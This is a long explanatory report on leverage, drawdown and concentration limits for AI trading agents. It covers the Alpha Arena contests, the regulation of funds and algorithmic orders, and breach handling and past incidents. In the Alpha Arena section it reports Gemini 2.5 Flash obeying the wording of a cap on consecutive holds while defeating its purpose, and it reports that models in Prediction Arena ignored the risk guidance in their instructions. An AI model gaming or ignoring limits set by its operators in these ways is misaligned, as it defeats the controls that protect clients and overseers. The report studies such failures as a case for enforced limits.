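Barton and colleagues found that orders closing a position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39% per position (interval 0.21% to 0.57%) compared with the agents' own exits. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. However, the simulator has no slippage, which makes any stop-loss look better than it is, and none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable. The protection also failed in practice when a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders during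 one 48-hour period. Barton and colleagues recommend a single instruction that opens the position and places its protective orders, so that no position opens unprotected.

### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the startup Nof1 began a public contest in which six language models each traded six cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid with $10,000 of real money until 3 November. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 instructed each model to maximise profit and let it choose its own position sizes and leverage. The software also showed each model its Sharpe ratio to discourage excessive risk. Nof1 describes no cap on gross leverage or drawdown.

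Nof1's design encouraged large positions. In early trials, fees consumed the profits from frequent small trades, so Nof1 introduced leverage, encouraged fewer and larger trades, and tied position size to the model's stated confidence. But it found that stated confidence seemed unrelated to trading performance.

Nof1's post includes a sample of the account run by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 20 October, the account had equity of $12,296 and three long positions worth $91,219, a gross leverage of 7.4. Bitcoin made up three-quarters of the positions' value, and the concentration measure H was 0.60. If all three prices had fallen by 2.7%, the account would have lost 20%. The model had ordered the Bitcoin position a day earlier, taking leverage from 1.2 to 7.7. Its reasoning for that order described "strict adherence to predefined risk thresholds" as paramount.

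All three positions had a stop-loss. By the model's figures, the positions put $1,949 at risk, or 16% of equity. Those figures measure losses from the purchase prices, but prices had risen since. If all three had fallen from their current prices to their stops, the account would have lost $4,569, or 37%. A drawdown limit counts that whole loss because the running peak includes unrealised gains. Bitcoin instead rose to the model's profit target, and that position closed at a gain.

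The account did much worse later. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder posted:

| Model | Final balance | Change from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

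The published figures differ slightly. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, for example, puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. On either figure, four of the six accounts would have broken a 20% drawdown limit. Claude's account ended at least 53% below its peak, since it had been worth $12,296 in October. DeepSeek's may also have broken the limit, despite finishing with a profit. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, a less authoritative source written during the contest, reports that the account was up 46% at one point, which implies a later drawdown of at least 28%.

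During testing, Nof1 also saw Gemini 2.5 Flash get round a rule that allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that it couldn't hold a fourth time, issued a command to set a trading plan, and then went back to holding, which kept to the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. Ambiguous wording caused other failures. When the instructions used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, the models behaved inconsistently until Nof1 clarified the terms. A mandate written in ordinary prose could easily contain similar ambiguities.

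In a later round, eight models traded US technology shares for two weeks in four contests, one of which used high leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026), republishing a Bloomberg article, reported that the accounts lost about a third of their combined capital and that six of the 32 results were profitable. According to the founder's announcement, quoted in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests. If both reports are right, the other seven models made money in two of their 28 attempts.

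### What a fortnight can show

The results of the first Alpha Arena contest, which lasted 17 days, are very weak evidence of which model trades best. If a cryptocurrency has a volatility of 50% a year, the 17-day return on an account holding it at a constant leverage of 7 would have a standard deviation of about 75%. The models also traded the same six coins on the same days, so their results provide much less evidence than six independent tests would. Nof1 itself warns that the contest was short, had a small sample and depended on the wording of its instructions.

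The fleet's record suggests that luck had a large effect on results. When Barton and colleagues ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and its counterpart gained $21. Agents that did well in one period were no more likely than others to do well in the next.

Compliance with limits would be easier to measure than trading skill, because an observer can check leverage at every decision. Two weeks of decisions made every few minutes would show how often a model exceeds a stated cap, at least in the market conditions of those two weeks. Alpha Arena can't be used to measure compliance with leverage or drawdown limits, because it seems to have set none.

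### Limits outside the model

Another contest, Prediction Arena, did combine written guidance with enforced limits. According to the summary in *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six models each traded $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days, and all lost between 16% and 31%. The only risk controls that held were those in code, which capped concentration in any one market at 15% and checked that the account was solvent. The models frequently ignored the risk guidance in their instructions. This supports enforcing limits outside the model, although the summary doesn't give figures for how often the models ignored the guidance or how far they departed from it.

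Wang and colleagues' own system, Raven-Agent, uses a forecasting module, which can be a language model, only to estimate the probability that a contract will pay out. Separate code decides how much to stake. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs q. If the estimated probability is p and the account is worth W, the stake is at most

¼ × (p − q)/(1 − q) × W

which is a quarter of the Kelly bet. With p = 60%, q = 50 cents and W = $1,000, the stake is $50. An action filter then checks the order against caps on the single trade, on total exposure and on all contracts tied to the same event. A stop-loss closes positions that have lost too much, and a drawdown halt blocks new ones once the account has fallen too far from its peak.

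The halt doesn't guarantee a drawdown limit, because the account keeps its open positions. Suppose an account has fallen from a peak of $1,000 to $860, just short of the 15% drawdown that triggers the halt, and $300 of its value is in open contracts. If all of them turn out worthless, the account drops to $560, a drawdown of 44%. A stop-loss may not help, since the price of a contract can jump straight to zero when the outcome becomes known. To guarantee the limit, the code would have to keep the value of open contracts within the cushion, as the rule by De Franco and colleagues also requires.

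Wang and colleagues tested the system by replaying a small archive of its past forecasts. The system earned 15.9% on the money staked, whereas betting equally on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Applying the system's filter but keeping the stakes equal lost 4.7%, so the filter alone didn't produce the profit. The test held positions until the outcome or a final valuation date, so it didn't use the stop-loss. In live trading, the system had made $53.92 on 20 predictions.

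Many trading agents lack such enforced limits. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 language-model systems for trading options, including eight interfaces run by brokers. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced some pre-trade limit outside the model, but only four calculated the maximum loss and enforced a cap on it before opening a position. The difference matters for options because a limit on order size doesn't cap the loss from selling a call option without owning the shares. That loss keeps growing as the share price rises.

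Academic designs have fewer safeguards. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 of them and found that none of the seven with published code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. None of the seven could send orders to a market, so they didn't yet need these limits, but anyone who connects one to a broker would need to add them. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, only 47 of the 80 trading systems come with a description of how orders are executed. Without one, a reader can't judge whether a stop-loss would have been filled at the stated price.

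Wang and Saxena also simulated a market in which 400 agents sold when prices fell. The agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic trading halts removed this effect, and so did hard loss limits enforced outside the model. The result comes from one simulated market, and the kind of limit probably matters. A limit that blocks further orders reduces selling in a crash, but one that closes positions, as many drawdown mandates require, adds to the selling.

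## Which rules require limits on funds and trading algorithms?

US and EU law restricts leverage in most funds sold to the public and requires brokers or trading firms to check automated orders before they reach a market. These rules don't require a fund to stop trading when its value falls a set amount below its peak. Drawdown limits nearly always come from a contract or the firm's own policy.

Fund rules apply to the fund and its manager, whether a person or a program picks the trades, while order rules apply to the firms that send orders to an exchange. Neither set of rules has separate requirements for reinforcement learning, so a learned policy must meet the same requirements as a hand-written program.

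### What a fund may hold

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 18f-4 in 2020 to limit derivatives in registered funds, which sell shares to the public. A fund with derivatives exposure above 10% of its net assets, excluding certain hedges, must pass a value-at-risk (VaR) test every business day. VaR is the loss that the fund is expected to exceed in only 1% of 20-day periods. It may normally be at most twice the VaR of an unleveraged reference portfolio, such as an index, or 20% of net assets if no suitable reference exists. Some closed-end funds have slightly higher limits.

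For a fund that holds only its reference index, the relative test works like a leverage cap of 2.0, because doubling the exposure doubles the VaR at any level of volatility. The absolute test permits more leverage in calm markets. If returns follow a normal distribution, a VaR of 20% corresponds to a volatility of about 30% a year. An index fund could then hold f = 1.5 when the index has a volatility of 20%, and f = 3.8 when it has a volatility of 8%. If volatility went back to 20%, the VaR of the fund with f = 3.8 would jump to 50% even if the fund made no trades. In practice the VaR would rise more slowly, since the rule requires the VaR model to use at least three years of market data.

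A US mutual fund may take ordinary loans only from banks, and its assets must be worth at least three times the amount borrowed, so it can borrow no more than half its equity.

The Investment Company Act of 1940 also restricts concentration, but only for funds that call themselves diversified. For three-quarters of its assets, such a fund may not put more than 5% in any one issuer. The limit applies when the fund buys. If a holding grows past 5% because its price has risen, the fund keeps its diversified status but can't buy more of that holding under the 75% part. Many private mandates also treat such passive breaches differently from active ones, which result from trades.

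EU retail funds, known as UCITS, have tighter concentration limits. The UCITS Directive caps holdings in one issuer at 5% of assets. National law may raise this to 10% if the holdings above 5% total no more than 40% of assets. A fund invested entirely in company shares must then hold at least 16 companies, four at 10% and twelve at 5%, which gives a concentration H of at most 0.07. Government bonds and index trackers have looser limits.

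This "5/10/40" rule is awkward for an action filter because a small trade can sharply raise the total that the rule caps at 40%. Suppose the holdings above 5% add up to 38% of the fund, and another stock makes up 4.8%. Buying more of that stock, worth 0.4% of the fund, raises it to 5.2%. The total then jumps to 43.2% and the fund is in breach, although no holding is near 10%.

Averaging two permitted portfolios can also breach the rule. For example, two permitted portfolios could hold the same 16 shares, one with shares 1 to 4 at 10% each and the other with shares 5 to 8 at 10% each, with the rest at 5% each. Their average would hold eight shares at 7.5% each, or 60% in total. An agent that explores permitted portfolios in training and then trades its average action could therefore break the rule on its first day of live trading.

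UCITS may temporarily borrow up to 10% of their assets. They must either keep their exposure through derivatives within their net assets or meet VaR limits like the American ones: 200% of a reference portfolio's VaR or 20% of net assets. If a fund exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control, the directive requires it to prioritize correcting the excess when it sells assets, with due regard to investors' interests.

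Hedge funds and other alternative funds have much more freedom. The EU's Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive requires managers to set a maximum leverage for each fund and show that the limit is reasonable and that the fund stays within it. Regulators can impose a lower limit if they see a threat to financial stability. A 2024 amendment, which member states had to put into national law by April 2026, added fixed caps for funds that originate loans: 175% of net assets for open-ended funds and 300% for closed-ended ones. These caps don't apply to a hedge fund that trades shares or futures.

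Rule 18f-4 does not cover US private funds or accounts that a manager runs for a single client. Their leverage depends on contracts and margin rules. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation T, for example, a broker that lends money to buy shares must normally collect half the price from the client, which limits leverage to 2.0 at the time of purchase.

### Where drawdown limits come from

None of these fund rules refers to the running peak M, and a fund can pass its VaR test every day while losing far more than a typical mandate allows. A fund that keeps its VaR at 20% has a volatility of about 30%. By the formula given earlier, its expected maximum drawdown over a year is about 38% if its returns have no trend.

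The closest rule to a drawdown limit in EU law is a client-reporting requirement, which does not restrict the manager's trading. Under Article 62 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a firm that manages a client's portfolio must tell the client when the portfolio's value has fallen by 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further multiple of 10%. The notice is due by the end of the business day on which the portfolio crosses the threshold.

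The rule also measures losses from the portfolio's value at the start of each reporting period, which usually lasts three months, rather than from its peak. In the report's first example, the account rose from 100 to 120 and fell to 102. If this happens within one reporting period, the drawdown is 15%, but the client gets no notice because the account is still above its starting value. An account that loses 9% in each of four quarters is down 31% after a year and may never have triggered a notice.

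The duty mainly protects retail clients. Under a 2021 EU amendment, professional clients, such as large pension funds, receive these reports only if they ask for them. The UK inherited the duty but has since dropped it.

In one clear case, regulation forces an account to close positions after a loss. Brokers sell retail clients contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on a price. EU and UK rules require the broker to start closing a client's positions when the account's equity falls to half the margin required for them. For an index position of 100 with a margin of 5, that happens when equity reaches 2.5. The trigger depends on the margin, not the account's peak equity, so a client who deposited 50 to support this position could lose 95% of it before the broker had to act.

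Drawdown limits for funds and managed accounts are therefore contractual or internal. Rule 18f-4 requires a fund that uses derivatives heavily to adopt its own measurable risk thresholds, and the EU directive requires managers of alternative funds to set risk limits. A firm can choose drawdown as one of its measures, but the regulator doesn't set the number. Once a firm has chosen a drawdown limit or promised one in a prospectus, ignoring it can be a regulatory failure as well as a broken promise.

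### Checks on automated orders

The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or alternative trading system themselves or let customers do so through them. Before an order goes out, the broker's system must reject it if it would take the customer over a preset credit or capital threshold. The system must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. A broker must run these checks on every customer's orders, including those of a large fund with its own risk department.

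The rule requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the customer can't set, change or switch off the threshold. A broker may use an outside supplier's software if the supplier is independent of the customer and only the broker can adjust the settings. It may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, under a written contract, but it can't hand over the credit and capital thresholds.

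An action filter inside the customer's trading system doesn't satisfy this requirement, however good it is. The SEC wanted to stop brokers from relying on fast-trading customers' own checks when lending those customers their exchange access. The requirement also affects brokerage firms that trade their own money with a learned policy. Such a firm would find it hard to argue that it controlled the limit if the policy, or software the policy can call, could edit the file that contains the threshold.

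The broker's threshold protects the broker and the market from losses that the customer can't cover, but it doesn't enforce the customer's mandate. A broker sees only the orders that go through it, so only the manager can calculate leverage for the whole portfolio. For example, a fund with a threshold of $30 million at each of two brokers could buy $60 million of shares without exceeding either.

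The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) requires firms that clear customers' futures trades to set risk limits on each account and screen orders against those limits. Agents that trade on a crypto exchange such as Hyperliquid generally have neither protection.

EU law places duties on the firm that runs the algorithm as well as on the broker. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms whose programs decide such things as when to send an order, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. The firm must have:

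- limits on the price, value and volume of each order and on the number of messages it sends to a venue
- a throttle that disables an algorithm after it has executed a set number of times, until a designated member of staff re-enables it
- market and credit risk limits, with automatic blocking of orders that would exceed the firm's thresholds
- real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by independent risk staff, with alerts within five seconds of the event
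- a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders at every venue

Staff can let a blocked order through only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. The kill switch that RTS 6 requires cancels orders but doesn't close positions, so a firm that uses it at a drawdown of 19% still holds the positions that caused the loss.

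RTS 6 generally does not cover a fund manager that sends its orders through a broker, because the EU's fund directives regulate the manager instead. The main algorithmic trading duties do apply to the manager if it joins a trading venue as a member. Otherwise the broker must apply its own controls, and as in the US, the client is not allowed to operate them.

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, so the UK and EU requirements started out the same. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been moving inherited EU rules into its own handbook, so a firm that trades in both places needs to check the two texts separately. The European Securities and Markets Authority's 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading guides national supervisors but doesn't amend the regulation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't list trading among its high-risk uses.

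### One order from the policy to the exchange

For example, a US fund might have net assets of $100 million and already own $4 million of a large company's shares. Its learned policy outputs a proposed order to buy another 60,000 shares at $50, which would cost $3 million. The client's mandate caps holdings in any one company's shares at 5% of net assets, and the order has a limit price of $53.

| Check | What it compares | Who sets the limit | What happens |
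|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's action filter | Holding after the trade with 5% of net assets | Client and manager | Cuts the order to 20,000 shares |
| Broker's capital threshold | The day's orders so far, $29.4 million, plus this one with $30 million | Broker alone | Rejects the order |
| Broker's error check | Price, size and repetition with normal orders | Broker alone | Passes the order once the threshold is higher |
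| Exchange's price band | Trade price with the average of the past few minutes | Exchanges, under a plan approved by the SEC | Prevents any trade above $52.50 |

The broker rejects an order that complies with the mandate because the fund has nearly used up its threshold for the day. The manager's trader can ask for a higher threshold. If the broker's risk staff raise it to $35 million, the policy can send the order again. If the policy instead resends the rejected order every second, the error check should block the duplicates.

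Suppose the order fills at $50.10. The fund now owns 100,000 shares worth $5.01 million, or 5.01% of its net assets, which is a tiny active breach of the 5% cap. The filter used the last price of $50 when it should have used the highest price the order allowed. The broker and the exchange wouldn't notice the breach because they don't know about the cap.

As with any check on orders, none of these prevents a drawdown breach if prices fall after the purchase.

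In the EU, the limits would apply in much the same way, but exchanges must also check the price, value and volume of each order themselves.

### When a firm retrains the policy

RTS 6 requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before first using it and before any substantial update. A person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The regulation doesn't define "substantial" with a number or mention retraining, so each firm has to decide which updates count.

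Retraining usually changes the neural network's weights but not the program's code. A firm that reviews only code changes would miss it, even though the weights determine which orders the policy sends. If the new version buys in situations where the old one sold, the firm can hardly call the update minor. A new reward, different observations or a looser action filter should also count as a material change, because each can alter how much risk the agent takes.

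Frequent small updates need particular care because they can add up to a large change. Suppose a policy retrains every night, and each update raises its average exposure by 1%. If the firm flags only changes of more than 5% since the previous night, it will never flag an update, yet after 100 nights the exposure will be 2.7 times what it was. If the firm instead compared each version with the last authorised version, it would catch the change on the fifth night.

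The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets. The firm must run them in an environment separate from live trading. The firm also needs a conformance test, which checks that the system exchanges messages correctly with the venue. A retrained policy will probably pass that test if its connection to the venue hasn't changed, but passing provides no evidence about its leverage. Before releasing the new version, the firm must set limits on the instruments the algorithm trades, the value and number of its orders, its positions and the venues it uses.

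A policy that keeps learning in the live market probably can't meet these requirements, because each update takes effect before anyone has tested it. A firm can avoid the problem by fixing the weights of the live policy, training a copy elsewhere and releasing the copy on a schedule. It might instead ask its approver to authorise a range of behaviour that a fixed filter enforces, but RTS 6 doesn't specify whether that is enough.

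For every material change to the software, the firm must record when it was made, who made it, who approved it and what changed. Describing the change is the hard part for a neural network, because a list of a million altered weights doesn't explain it. A useful record would include both versions of the policy, the training data, the reward, the filter's settings and a comparison of how the two versions act in the same situations. RTS 6 doesn't list these items, but without them the firm would struggle to explain the change to a regulator, who can demand details of its strategies and limits. Each year the firm must also review its algorithms and controls and produce a validation report.

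US rules concentrate on the broker's controls. Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker must keep a written description of its controls, review their effectiveness every year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule. No SEC rule requires every owner of a trading algorithm to retest it after retraining. The CFTC proposed testing requirements for futures traders in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires the person at a brokerage firm who is primarily responsible for a "significant modification" of an algorithmic share-trading strategy to register as a securities trader. A data scientist who retrains such a strategy may therefore have to register and pass the qualifying exam.

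The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, deals more directly with models that update as new data arrive. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, recommends that firms monitor these models more often, run new tests where necessary, and alert the staff whom an update affects. It also recommends that firms define acceptable performance, preferably before they see the results, and have people who didn't design the system monitor it after release. The draft warns that undoing a bad update by returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible with some kinds of AI.

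One large bank described in the draft applied such tests to a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model didn't consistently outperform the simpler one already in use, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in production. The bank postponed deploying the new model and kept the old one.

Language-model agents can change without the firm retraining them, because the supplier may update the model or an owner may rewrite the instructions. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final version of the guidance as saying that agents' actions and capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". To treat these agents like other trading algorithms, a firm would have to include prompts, tools and model versions in its change procedure.

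### Kill switches for a whole market

A firm's kill switch stops that firm's orders, and the Bank of England is considering whether markets need a similar control that covers every firm. In the speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described research into "whether guardrails are needed" to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These guardrails would be comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches. She didn't propose a rule or say what would trigger them.

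Exchanges already have circuit breakers that respond to prices. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 pauses US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it until the next day. A switch for faulty models would presumably have to respond to the models' behaviour, so someone would need to recognise the fault while the market was still moving. Either kind of halt adds to gap risk for an agent with a drawdown limit.

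Breeden's most immediate concern about AI is its growing ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In trading, she described the risk that many agents react to the same trigger and worsen a market fall. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which design features of agents cause this herding. The work began under some political pressure. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected that description in an April letter that mentioned the simulations, as Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported.

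Breeden also asked whether designers could write public policy goals into agents' objective functions. For a reinforcement-learning agent, that would mean adding a term to the reward. The experiments with mandate penalties suggest that this would make harmful trades rarer but wouldn't rule them out. Breeden's view that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research is based on the FMSB's review of practitioners, discussed earlier, so it doesn't independently confirm that review.

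The Financial Stability Board's June draft concentrates on controls inside each firm. For AI agents, it suggests:

- a list of prohibited actions and of actions that need a person's approval
- approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value
- an individual identifier for each agent, and a record of its transactions and the main steps behind them
- limits on the data, systems and other agents that it can reach
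- a kill switch, which may shut the agent down or gradually return control to people

An approval threshold works only if it applies to the combined total of transactions. If the threshold were $5 million per order, an agent could buy $6 million of an asset in ten orders of $600,000 without approval. It could do this without trying to evade the threshold, because execution algorithms routinely split large orders.

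Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve every action, but that depends on the agent's job. Someone could review the thirteen daily decisions of the agent that trades an index fund every half hour, whereas nobody could approve each quote from a market maker. For a market-making agent, people can approve changes to the limits, and software has to apply the limits to the orders.

The draft has no legal force and leaves each firm to decide which practices suit its size and risks. In its announcement, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said that it hadn't developed the practices to address the recent risks from frontier AI models, but that some would help.

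The final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, includes stronger recommendations on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it describes more intensive human oversight as critical for higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A firm could require a trading agent to seek approval when its drawdown reaches 10% or its leverage nears the cap.

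The Financial Stability Board also removed a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change is sensible for trading because an employee given a profit target usually understands that the firm's loss limits still apply, but training a policy only on profit doesn't teach it those limits.

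## What follows when an automated trader breaches a limit?

A fund manager has to detect a breach, classify it as active or passive, bring the portfolio back within its limits, and report the breach where the rules require. If an active breach lost money, the party that caused it usually has to compensate the client.

### Detection and classification

Luxembourg, the largest fund centre in Europe, has unusually detailed rules on breaches. Its financial regulator, the CSSF, set them out in Circular 24/856, which has applied since January 2025 to UCITS and several other types of fund. The manager must check a trade against the fund's limits before placing it and again afterwards, at the latest when the fund next calculates its value. For limits measured against net assets, a check at each valuation is normally enough, but a fund that trades heavily between valuations also needs checks during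 the day. Otherwise, an agent could raise leverage from 1.9 to 2.4 in the morning and return to 1.9 by the close without anyone noticing.

The CSSF treats a breach as passive only if it was beyond the fund's control, for example because falling prices shrank the fund's net assets. Almost every other breach is active, including one that results from human error or a software failure. If an action filter uses out-of-date prices and therefore approves a purchase that breaches a limit, the breach is active.

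A breach can be active when nobody has traded. In its answers to questions about the circular, the CSSF (2024) gives the example of a maturing bond that leaves a fund with more than 20% of its assets on deposit at one bank. The manager knew the repayment date and could have prepared for it, so the breach is active. A learned policy that doesn't observe repayment dates could easily cause such a breach.

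Breaches are harder to classify when an agent keeps its leverage at the cap, because any fall in prices then causes one. The CSSF gives price moves as an example of a passive cause, but a manager who leaves no room for an ordinary fall can hardly call the breach unforeseeable. Managers also have a reason to classify breaches as passive, since they then don't have to pay compensation. The CSSF has auditors check a sample of the breaches that funds classify as passive.

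### Time to correct, and reports

Managers usually get more time to correct a passive breach because nobody at the fund caused it and because a forced sale can cost investors more than the breach does. If every fund over its limit had to sell on the day of a market fall, they would all sell at poor prices. If managers had to compensate investors for passive breaches, they would also be insuring them against market losses. But leverage of 2.2 is just as risky for the client however it came about, so the manager can't leave it uncorrected indefinitely.

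Rule 18f-4, which limits derivatives use by registered US funds, requires a fund that fails its VaR test to return to compliance promptly, whether the breach was active or passive (eCFR, *§ 270.18f-4 Exemption from the requirements of section 18 and section 61*).

| | UCITS in Luxembourg, active breach | UCITS in Luxembourg, passive breach | US fund over its VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Directly after detection | Within a reasonable time, as a priority when the fund sells assets | Promptly, in the best interests of the fund and its shareholders |
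| Report | To the CSSF, at the latest 4 to 8 weeks after detection | None to the CSSF, but the fund's directors must monitor the breach | To the board and the SEC if the breach lasts more than five business days |
| Compensation | The party at fault pays for any loss | None under the circular | No provision in the rule |

The five business days in the US rule are a deadline for reporting, not for correction. If the fund is still over its limit after that, its derivatives risk manager must tell the board in writing how and by when the fund will comply. A second report, due within 30 calendar days of the breach, must explain how the fund came back into compliance and what had kept it over the limit. If the fund is still over the limit by then, the risk manager must keep updating the board. The fund must also report to the SEC on Form N-RN, as U.S. Bank notes in its guidance on the rule.

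A fund that is exempt from the VaR test because it uses few derivatives also has five business days to bring its exposure back down if it rises above the 10% threshold. After that, the adviser must tell the board whether the fund will cut the exposure within 30 calendar days of the breach or adopt the full set of rules.

In Luxembourg, a UCITS that exceeds the level of leverage in its prospectus doesn't have to notify the CSSF, and neither does a regulated alternative fund that exceeds the leverage limit it disclosed to investors. The CSSF still expects the manager to monitor and correct the excess. A client who wants to be told about such a breach should therefore put a reporting duty in the contract.

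### From 2.0 to 2.4 times leverage

Suppose a client's contract caps gross leverage at 2.0 and adopts the CSSF's approach to breaches. The account has $120 million in equity and holds $240 million of an index fund, half bought with borrowed money. Prices fall, and the agent then borrows another $20 million to buy more. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Event | Positions | Debt | Equity | Gross leverage |
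|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | 120 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Prices fall by 8.3% | 220 | 120 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Agent buys 20 | 240 | 140 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Prices fall by another 5% | 228 | 140 | 88 | 2.59 |

The rise in leverage from 2.0 to 2.2 is a passive breach, and the manager has a reasonable time to sell the excess $20 million. The purchase that takes leverage from 2.2 to 2.4 is an active breach, which the manager has to reverse as soon as it finds out.

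Suppose the manager finds out a week later, after the second fall. The CSSF's default for calculating the loss is the accounting method, which compares what the excess position cost with what it sold for. The agent paid $20 million for shares that now sell for $19 million, so the manager owes the account $1 million plus trading costs. The account has lost $32 million in total, but nearly all of that came from positions it held before the purchase.

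The client might ask for $2 million, arguing that at leverage of 2.2 the agent should have been selling $20 million of shares, and that those shares also lost $1 million in the second fall. The manager would reply that it still had time to correct the passive breach. That defence is weak for an index fund, which the agent could have sold within minutes, and stronger for shares that rarely trade.

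The wording of the limit can change the result even more. If the contract caps borrowing instead of leverage, the accounting method counts only the interest on the excess loan. At 6% a year, a week's interest on $20 million is about $23,000.

A fund may instead use the economic method if its written policy provides for it. This method compares the result of the excess position with what the same money would have earned in a portfolio that obeyed the rules. In this example the permitted portfolio is the same index fund, which fell by 5%, so the loss comes to zero before costs. But without the breach the client wouldn't have owned the extra $20 million of shares, so the method is a poor measure of the harm from excess leverage. It makes sense when a manager bought a forbidden share instead of a permitted one. The CSSF forbids choosing a comparison to minimise compensation.

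If prices had risen by 5%, the account would have kept the $1 million profit. The manager can set gains on one breach against losses on another only if the two are closely linked and overlap in time. It also has to compensate the fund in one full payment and can't charge the fund for the cost of putting things right. When compensation for a UCITS exceeds €50,000, an auditor must write a special report on the breach, so the choice between $1 million and $23,000 also affects how closely anyone examines it.

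If the mandate also limits drawdown to 20%, the account's equity floor is $96 million. Even if the agent had cut leverage to 2.0 immediately after the first fall, the second fall would have reduced equity to $90 million. The leverage breach made the drawdown deeper, but the account would have broken its drawdown limit anyway.

The manager may also correct a breach by selling something other than what the agent bought. In an example from the CSSF, a UCITS buys shares in company A, and its positions that each exceed 5% of the fund then total 43%, over the limit of 40%. The fund may sell shares in company B instead, and may measure the loss on either company's shares. Suppose the excess is $3 million, A has since fallen by 4% and B has risen by 1%. The loss is $120,000 if measured on A, but the manager owes nothing if it is measured on B. A fund without a written policy has to use A. The choice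 matters for a filter that corrects portfolios by projection, because projection may well sell shares the agent didn't buy.

A court may calculate the loss differently. SST Law's *Update on investment fund investor protection rules* lists only one known Luxembourg judgment, from July 2023, that had considered the earlier version of the circular.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million after a faulty software update on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after filling the customers' orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and left Knight with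 unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, long and short combined.

Knight's unwanted trades went into an account with a gross position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any control that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits and sent no alerts. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. One of Knight's trading groups did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

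Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss. Knight did not admit or deny the findings, and by then it had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. According to the FCA, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in European markets. The firm had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and the trader could dismiss a pop-up of warnings without reading them all. The mistake reportedly cost Citigroup about $48 million.

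The algorithm worked as designed and spread the order over the day, so by the time the trader cancelled the rest, it had sold less than 1% of the amount it received. That was still 24 times what the trader had intended to sell.

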